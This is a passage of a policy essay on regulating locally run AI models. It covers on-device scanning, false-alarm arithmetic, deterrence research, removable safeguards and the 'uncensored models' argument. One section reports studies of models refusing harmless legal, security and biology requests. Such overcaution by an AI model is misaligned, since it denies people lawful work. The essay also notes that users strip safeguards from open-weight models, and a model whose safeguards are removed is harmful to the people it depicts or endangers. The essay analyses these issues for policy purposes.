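A cross-party group led by the Conservative peer Lord Nash and the Labour MP Jess Phillips wants to go further, with filters that detect and block child abuse images on every smartphone and tablet, whatever the owner's age (Bergmann, 2026, *Großbritannien*). A filter that only blocks images is much less intrusive than one that also reports them, and its mistakes do less damage, but it wouldn't help the police find offenders. The proposal also leaves out desktop computers, where people are most likely to run an image model, and an owner who controls a desktop's operating system could probably switch such a filter off.

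A classifier is even less useful in Case A. It can detect a naked adult, but not whether the person consented or whether the picture is a deepfake or an ordinary photograph between lovers. In Case C it would have to read people's private text and judge whether a chemistry question was dangerous.

### An invented calculation of false alarms

Suppose a country has 50 million devices, and one in 10,000 of them holds AI-generated abuse images. A classifier on every device recognises 90% of these collections. It also makes a mistake on one innocent picture in two million, and each device gains 2,000 pictures a year. About one innocent device in 1,000 will then produce a false alarm each year. All these numbers are invented. The share of flagged devices that really contain abuse images is

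share = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the proportion of devices with such images (0.0001), *d* the proportion of those that the classifier catches (0.9) and *f* the proportion of innocent devices that it flags (0.001). The answer is about 8%. The system would catch 4,500 offenders and flag roughly 50,000 innocent people. A classifier this accurate on individual pictures still produces mostly false alarms, because so few devices contain anything illegal.

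Apple's threshold of thirty matches was meant to keep mistaken matches from flagging innocent users. Waiting for several flagged pictures would remove nearly all mistakes if they fell on devices at random, and it would still catch most offenders, who tend to have large collections. But a classifier's mistakes cluster on particular devices. Parents who photograph their toddler in the bath will do it often, and a classifier that misreads one picture is likely to misread the next. Suppose one device in 10,000 belongs to a family like this.

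| | Report after one flagged picture | Report after several |
|---|---|---|
| Devices with abuse images that the system reports | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Innocent devices that the system reports | about 50,000 | about 5,000 |
| Share of reports that are correct | about 8% | about 47% |

Human reviewers could clear most innocent families, but only by looking at naked pictures of their children. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a medical appointment. Google's system flagged the photos, and the company closed his account. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google didn't restore the account. The *New York Times* reported the case in 2022.

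Supporters of scanning can fairly reply that the share of correct reports could be higher. If one device in 1,000 held such images, 47% of the reports in the first column would be correct, and a better classifier would raise that share further. They can also point out that the police already handle many mistaken reports. The objection about searching people without suspicion would remain, and it is stronger here than for cloud storage, because it is much harder to do without a disk than without Dropbox.

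### Software that reports and downloads with conditions

A law could instead require the programs that run local models to log prompts or report forbidden ones. Many of these programs are open source, so anyone could delete the logging or reporting code and publish a version without it, just as users remove filters now. A restriction built into the graphics card would be harder to evade, but Nvidia's similar limit on cryptocurrency mining did not last. In 2021 it sold cards that slowed down when mining Ethereum, to leave more cards for gamers. Miners soon found partial ways round the limit, and by May 2022 a mining company had removed it completely. Detecting a forbidden picture would also be much harder than detecting a standard mining calculation.

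Governments could require hosts to check the identity of anyone who downloads an image model capable of producing nudity. This would deter some casual users and give police a record to check when they already have a suspect. It would be a poor way to find suspects, because nearly everyone on the list would have downloaded the model for lawful reasons. It also would not affect copies people already have, and users can upload models to other sites, as they did after Civitai's ban.

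The Home Office's October guidance covers people who publish and sell adapted models. Police achieve more by enforcing the rules against them than against private users, because publishers and sellers have to advertise. Removing one popular model might prevent more private deepfakes than prosecuting several of its users, at least until somebody uploads a replacement.

### Do rarely enforced laws still deter?

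Defenders of creation and possession offences can argue that these laws reduce offending even if the police don't catch most offenders. Some people will obey because the act is a crime. Others may overestimate the risk of arrest, or feel that even a small chance is too much when a conviction could end a career or a marriage.

Research on deterrence gives this argument limited support. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed the evidence several times, concludes that the likelihood of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the sentence. For a careful local user, that likelihood is very low, and raising the maximum penalty won't change it much.

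People also have to know about a law before it can deter them. *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes*, a release by Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council, describes a survey in which most respondents thought a sexual deepfake was less harmful to its victim than several other offences, such as phone theft or scams. The council attributes this partly to poor understanding of the law and of the consequences of making such material.

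A warning at the right moment might deter more people than a rarely used statute. In a randomised trial published in 2022, Jeremy Prichard and colleagues tested warnings on a fake website that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography. They showed a warning to some of the 419 people who tried to enter. Of those who saw no warning, 73% tried to go on to the site, compared with 38% to 52% of those who saw one, depending on the message. The most effective messages said that the material might be illegal or that police can trace internet addresses. A host could show a similar message to anyone downloading a model made for nudity. The message about tracing would be less convincing for local use, because users know that nobody can see what they do after the download, but the message about illegality would still be true.

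Offences of creation and possession also let prosecutors bring charges over files that police find during another investigation. If officers search a stalker's laptop and find deepfakes of his victim that he never sent, prosecutors don't have to prove that he planned to send them. The extra charge may add little to his sentence, since the English creation offence carries at most six months. It matters more if the stalking charge fails, or if the pictures show women who weren't part of the original complaint and who now have their own case.

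A possession offence can also justify a search that uncovers something worse, as it did with Braun. That benefit depends on the link between images and abuse in person, which is uncertain for generated images. If police treat the offence mainly as a reason to search, its burden will fall on people they already wanted to investigate. Dubber made a similar complaint about American possession laws. This problem is especially likely with an offence that police almost never discover on its own, because two men with identical files will be treated differently if only one of them attracts attention for another reason.

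## Is there a case for safeguards the user can remove?

Police rarely learn of a private file, so a local user is restrained mostly by the software or their own judgement. The software's safeguards are weak because anyone with the weights can remove them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since its release. A critic can therefore call such safeguards symbolic, arguing that people with bad intentions remove them, everyone else puts up with them, and the public feels safer than it is.

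Safeguards might be useful even if the user can remove them. They might deter people acting on impulse, or stop a model from producing forbidden material the user never wanted. A user who has removed one may struggle to claim that a later image was an accident. Including one may also make it easier for a developer to convince a court that it took reasonable care.

### Small obstacles

The best evidence about friction comes from warnings shown to people looking for illegal or nearly illegal sexual material. In Prichard's trial with a fake "barely legal" site, warnings made many people turn back. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention programmes, rates such warnings as effective, partly because of that trial, though the trial compared two groups of only about 100 people each.

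Prichard's team then ran a larger trial, published in 2022 as *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*. An advertisement on a fitness website offered men free pornography if they uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The researchers randomly assigned the 528 who clicked on it to three groups. Of those sent straight to the fake site, 60% tried to go on, compared with 43% of those who first saw a text warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, and 38% of those who saw the same warning with an animation. Many people turned back even though they could dismiss the warning with a click, which is at least as easy as getting past a filter on a local model.

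Larger studies of real searches found smaller effects. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) studied a change Google made in February 2025 to the box it shows above the results of such searches. The old box mainly told people how to report abuse images, while the new one emphasised the consequences of looking for them and linked to confidential help. The study compared almost 700,000 search sessions in nine countries with about 370,000 in countries that had no box. The change reduced the share of sessions with a further search of this kind by 3.8 percentage points. Because this is the effect of improving an existing warning, it probably understates the effect of introducing one where there was none.

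The least encouraging result comes from Ahmia, a search engine for the Tor network, which hides its users' identities. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) reports that new messages raised the share of warnings that led to a click on a help link from 8.73% to 15.67%, but didn't detectably reduce searches for abuse material. The paper suggests that Ahmia's earlier measures may already have put off the people who were easiest to deter. People who run models locally are also hard to trace, so a warning about arrest may have as little effect on them.

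Limits on medicine pack sizes are a useful comparison because anyone can get round them by visiting another shop. In 1998 the UK restricted packs of paracetamol (acetaminophen) to 16 tablets in ordinary shops and 32 in pharmacies. Average annual deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales fell from 212 to 154, about 27%. But Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, compared this fall with deaths from other drugs and other methods of suicide, and found little evidence that the rules had caused it.

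Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, disagree. They point out that the pack-size rules also covered aspirin, so a similar fall in aspirin deaths could be a sign that the rules worked. They think the limits probably helped, though much less than the government had hoped. In one London study, 46% of overdose patients had bought potentially toxic amounts in ways that went against the spirit of the rules. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* reports that other research found no benefit in Scotland.

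A gun lock can stop people other than the owner, who has the key. David Grossman and colleagues (2005) compared 106 guns with which someone under 20 had shot themselves, or had accidentally shot another person, with 480 guns from other homes. The odds of involvement in such a shooting were about 73% lower for guns kept locked, although families who lock up their guns may be more careful in other ways too. Similarly, a filter with a password could keep a teenager from misusing a model on the family computer, even though the parent who set the password can switch it off.

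None of these comparisons fits local models exactly. A shop limits every purchase and Google can show its box after every search, but a local user has to remove a safeguard only once, which leaves no obstacle to later impulses. Installing a local model also takes some planning, so the most impulsive people may never get that far. Friction is most likely to help someone who installed a model for an ordinary reason, such as privacy, and only later thought of making a picture of a colleague.

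### Accidents and excuses

Removability matters least when the user doesn't want the forbidden output. An image model may produce nudity that nobody requested, or make an adult look like a child. A user who dislikes such results has no reason to switch the filter off, so it can be useful even without tamper resistance. I know of no good measurement of how often this happens on home computers. In earlier research that Umbach and colleagues cite, most people who admitted viewing abuse images said they had first found them by accident. They may have said so to excuse themselves, but if their accounts are often true, preventing unwanted exposure could matter a good deal.

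Switching a safeguard off may also help show what the user wanted. A man charged with creating an intimate deepfake of a woman could say he asked for a portrait and the model produced a nude. His account is hard to believe if he had disabled a filter that would have blocked the picture, and harder still if he had trained an add-on on her photographs.

Removing a safeguard often doesn't prove intent. A man who turned off a nudity filter to draw life models is more likely to get an unwanted picture than one who left it on. He has accepted that risk, but the English offence requires him to have created the image intentionally. A user may also have downloaded a model with its safeguards already removed because people recommended it for fiction.

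Removing a safeguard is weaker evidence against a user when many innocent users remove it too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 100 users of an image model makes intimate deepfakes and that 95% of them have disabled its filter. If 40% of the other users have disabled it too, only about 2% of the people without a filter make deepfakes. If only 2% of the others have disabled it, the figure is about 32%. Neither figure is close to proof, but the comparison suggests that removing a narrow safeguard, such as one that only stops the model undressing people in uploaded photographs, would be better evidence than removing a filter that blocks all nudity. Prosecutors who have the user's saved prompts will rarely need evidence of either kind.

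### What a safeguard shows about the developer

A developer facing a negligence claim can cite its safeguards as evidence of care, and courts may compare them with industry practice. A safeguard that the developer knows users can easily remove still counts as some evidence, because many users will leave it on. How much it counts should depend on whether the developer tested it and what the tests showed.

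Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's safety tests of Beam, an open-weight language model with about 500 billion weights, too large for an ordinary home computer. In conversations covering 15 kinds of harm, Beam refused harmful requests or redirected the user in 88.9% of cases. Two quantised versions scored 88.5% and 89.7%, which is reassuring because compressing a model can weaken its refusals.

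Reflection AI also asked 20 people without a science education to spend five hours planning how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, half of them with Beam and half with Kimi K3. Experts gave a score of zero to nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but acknowledged that the trial was small and included no laboratory work. The figures are also for the model as released, so a court would want to know what the developer had done about altered versions.

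Özcan and colleagues write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, but presented no comparable evaluations. Without a common standard, "we can only take their word for it". A developer could then include a weak safeguard mainly for legal protection, and a court would have little to compare it with. For a model made specifically to produce nudes, a removable safeguard would do little to meet England's "all reasonable steps" test.

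### "It's my computer"

The software developer Eric Hartford made the best-known case against refusals on local machines in *Uncensored Models* (2023). He has published several language models with the refusals removed. His central argument is that he owns his computer, so a model running on it should answer his questions without arguing, just as his car drives where he wants and his knife cuts what he wants.

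He also argues that no single set of values is the correct one to build into a model, and that different religious and political groups deserve models that suit them. He adds that refusals interfere with lawful uses, such as writing novels that contain murder and torture, erotic role play for adults, and asking how a bomb works, which is very different from building one. Finally, he argues that people who want to add their own values to a model need a version without somebody else's values already built in.

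Hartford accepts that refusals are sensible for a public chatbot, and tells readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output. In a later post, *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, he printed an AI-written reply about the risk of misuse and said that both sides had some validity, though he still thought his own argument was stronger. He also started the Dolphin series of models. According to the description of a more recent Dolphin model, reproduced on AlphaNeural's *Dolphin X1 8B* page, "the system owner" has control and decides the model's alignment.

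Privacy strengthens the argument. A word processor doesn't stop a novelist from typing a rape scene, and a private draft affects nobody. If a company abroad decides which scenes her software will help with, it gains some control over what she can write in her own home. The people the company is worried about can still download a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

However, owning a computer doesn't settle what someone may do to other people with it. If Benn and Kirkpatrick are right, a man who makes an intimate deepfake wrongs the woman in it even if he owns the hardware. Buying a machine also doesn't entitle someone to one without safety features. One of Hartford's own examples is a lighter, and since 1994 American rules have required disposable lighters to be difficult for small children to use, although any adult can work them. Staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission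 estimated in 2002 that this had reduced fires started by children under five by 58%.

A removable safeguard also leaves the owner in control. Hartford's argument is a good objection to a law against removing refusals or a ban on models without them, but a much weaker objection to including refusals by default. And "the system owner" may be an employer or a parent, who by the same argument may keep the safeguards on for everyone who uses the machine.

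### When models refuse harmless requests

Default safeguards still have a drawback if they block lawful work. To measure how often this happens, Reflection AI recently gave 13 open-weight models a sample of 100,000 ordinary prompts. The models refused between 1.7% and 4.3% of them, though some of those refusals were probably justified because the sample may have included harmful requests.

The figures are much worse near sensitive subjects. In Reflection AI's safety tests, Beam answered 87.7% of clearly harmless requests and 70.8% of grey-area requests that it should also have answered. Reflection AI counted redirecting the user as a failure on these requests, even when the reply was useful, so the figures may slightly overstate the problem. Even so, people whose work involves crime or illness will be refused far more often than people planning a holiday.

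Lawyers and courts have a particularly good reason to run models locally, because they often can't send confidential files to an outside company. For *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) ran four small open-weight models on one gaming card and gave them harmless requests that sounded alarming. Three of the models refused significantly more often when told that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a supreme court. The researchers then asked the models to extract information from real Swiss criminal judgments. Llama 3.1 refused 69.0% of the English passages with the supreme court introduction, up from 18.8% without it. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused no more than 0.5% of passages in any language, with or without the introduction.

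In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in computer security. They used 2,390 prompts from an American competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Overall, three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of these legitimate requests. Llama 3.3, the open-weight model, refused 6.6%, and the highest rate among the hosted models was 19.5%. For requests about making a system more secure, the refusal rate was 43.8%. The models refused prompts that mentioned authorisation more often than the others, perhaps because attackers often claim to be authorised too. Campbell and colleagues argue that the burden of refusals falls on defenders, because attackers can use models that don't refuse.

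Hosted services can be stricter still. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent prompts about protein design to 19 models through online services and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Almost all refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same policy code, so Weidener and colleagues attribute them mainly to the service rather than the weights. A biologist who meets such refusals has a good reason to switch to a local model, which may have no such filter.

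These results support much of Hartford's complaint, but they don't show that a model must refuse either every sensitive request or none. In Reflection AI's test of biology requests, Meta's Muse Glimmer, which is small enough for consumer hardware, refused 77.1% of the dangerous requests and answered at least 97.7% of the harmless ones. Reducing wrongful refusals also gives lawful users less reason to remove the safeguards, which preserves both the friction and whatever removal can show about intent.

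### Protecting others and protecting the user

A safeguard against intimate deepfakes protects the person depicted, so the user can't object that it treats him like a child. He has little lawful interest in the picture, and if he is acting on a passing impulse, he may well stop when the program refuses. The inconvenience to other users can also be minor. A model can't recognise most private individuals, but a developer can train it not to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph. Adults who want such pictures of themselves would have to change a setting.

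A removable safeguard probably does little to stop committed collectors of sexual images of children who don't exist, but it can still prevent accidental output, and few lawful users would lose anything. It could also link to a confidential help service. The dark web study suggests that anonymous people will follow such a link, and a local program can show it without reporting anything to anyone.

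Refusals are less well targeted when users ask for weapon instructions, because someone who is merely curious is usually harmless and gives up, while someone planning an attack has more reason to look for an altered version of the model. Leaving the dangerous knowledge out of the training data makes more sense, because a user can't restore it by changing a setting.

Text that harms the user raises the question of paternalism, or interference with people for their own good. Mill would let an adult take such risks, and a safeguard that the adult can't remove would be hard to reconcile with his view. A removable one is easier to defend, because it delays a person in crisis but leaves the decision to an adult who has thought about it. The 2026 Australian study *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes* supports smaller packs to limit impulsive overdoses,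 but finds them unlikely to prevent repeated ones, which call for aftercare. A removable safeguard on a model probably has the same limit.

Developers should therefore provide separate settings for different risks, so that a novelist who turns off the filter on violence doesn't lose the model's careful response to a suicidal message. Refusing to answer such a message may also be wrong, since it can leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to. Replying with concern and details of a helpline is better, and an adult has little reason to turn that response off.

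### Safeguards as messages

Some people would defend a safeguard even if it stopped nobody, because it expresses what society thinks of the conduct it is meant to prevent. Legal scholars have developed this idea for statutes. In *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996), Cass Sunstein argued that legislators can use laws to change social norms as well as to threaten punishment. His examples include rules on littering and on cleaning up after dogs, which many people follow although officials rarely enforce them.

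Richard McAdams's *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015) identifies two ways law can influence behaviour without relying on punishment. The first is coordination. Drivers who want to avoid a collision will follow a sign that tells one of them to give way, since each expects the other to follow it too. The second is information. A new law can show people that a risk is greater than they thought or that their neighbours disapprove of something.

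Coordination has little to do with private outputs, because nobody else sees what the user does. Information matters more. The survey that Britain's police chiefs described found that many people underestimate the harm of sexual deepfakes, so a refusal with a short explanation might teach a user about that harm. Software design can also convey a norm. If almost every image program refuses to undress people in photographs, a user who has to search for one that will do it learns that the request isn't normal.

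The message a safeguard sends isn't enough to justify a large burden on everyone else. A developer can explain that something is illegal in a sentence on the screen, without refusing requests from lawyers. A model that refuses to summarise a court judgment also weakens the message, because users learn that a refusal is little evidence that they are doing anything wrong. Sunstein himself warned against supporting a law for the statement it makes while ignoring its bad effects. His warning also applies to a safeguard that makes the public feel safe and gives politicians an excuse to neglect better measures. If the burden is small, as it is for a default against undressing strangers, the message is a reasonable additional benefit.

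### Duties at release and duties for users

A legislature could require developers to include safeguards, or forbid users to remove them. Developers are few and easy to identify, and a regulator can examine a model before or after release without entering anyone's home. Users who never change the settings would benefit from the start.

A general ban on removing safeguards would be much harder to justify. It would cover novelists and defence lawyers as well as people making deepfakes, and the police would have to search computers to enforce it. Since 1998, American copyright law has generally prohibited people from bypassing the digital locks on films and software, and officials have had to consider new exemptions every three years for lawful uses such as repair and teaching. A similar rule for AI would need exemptions for fiction, medicine and research, and probably for anyone whose model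 refused a harmless request. It would also add little to the laws against making or adapting a model for specific kinds of abuse.

A duty to keep safeguards on makes more sense for someone who runs a model for other people. A school or company can control the settings on its machines, and the people using them may not know which safeguards it has removed. An adult running a model at home has no such responsibility unless a child uses the same computer.

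The duty on developers should also be limited to what they can achieve. They can leave protections on by default, give each risk its own setting, and explain what a user is about to switch off. They can also publish how often their model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. A small developer could meet much of this duty by reusing someone else's filter, though it would still need to test the filter with its own model.
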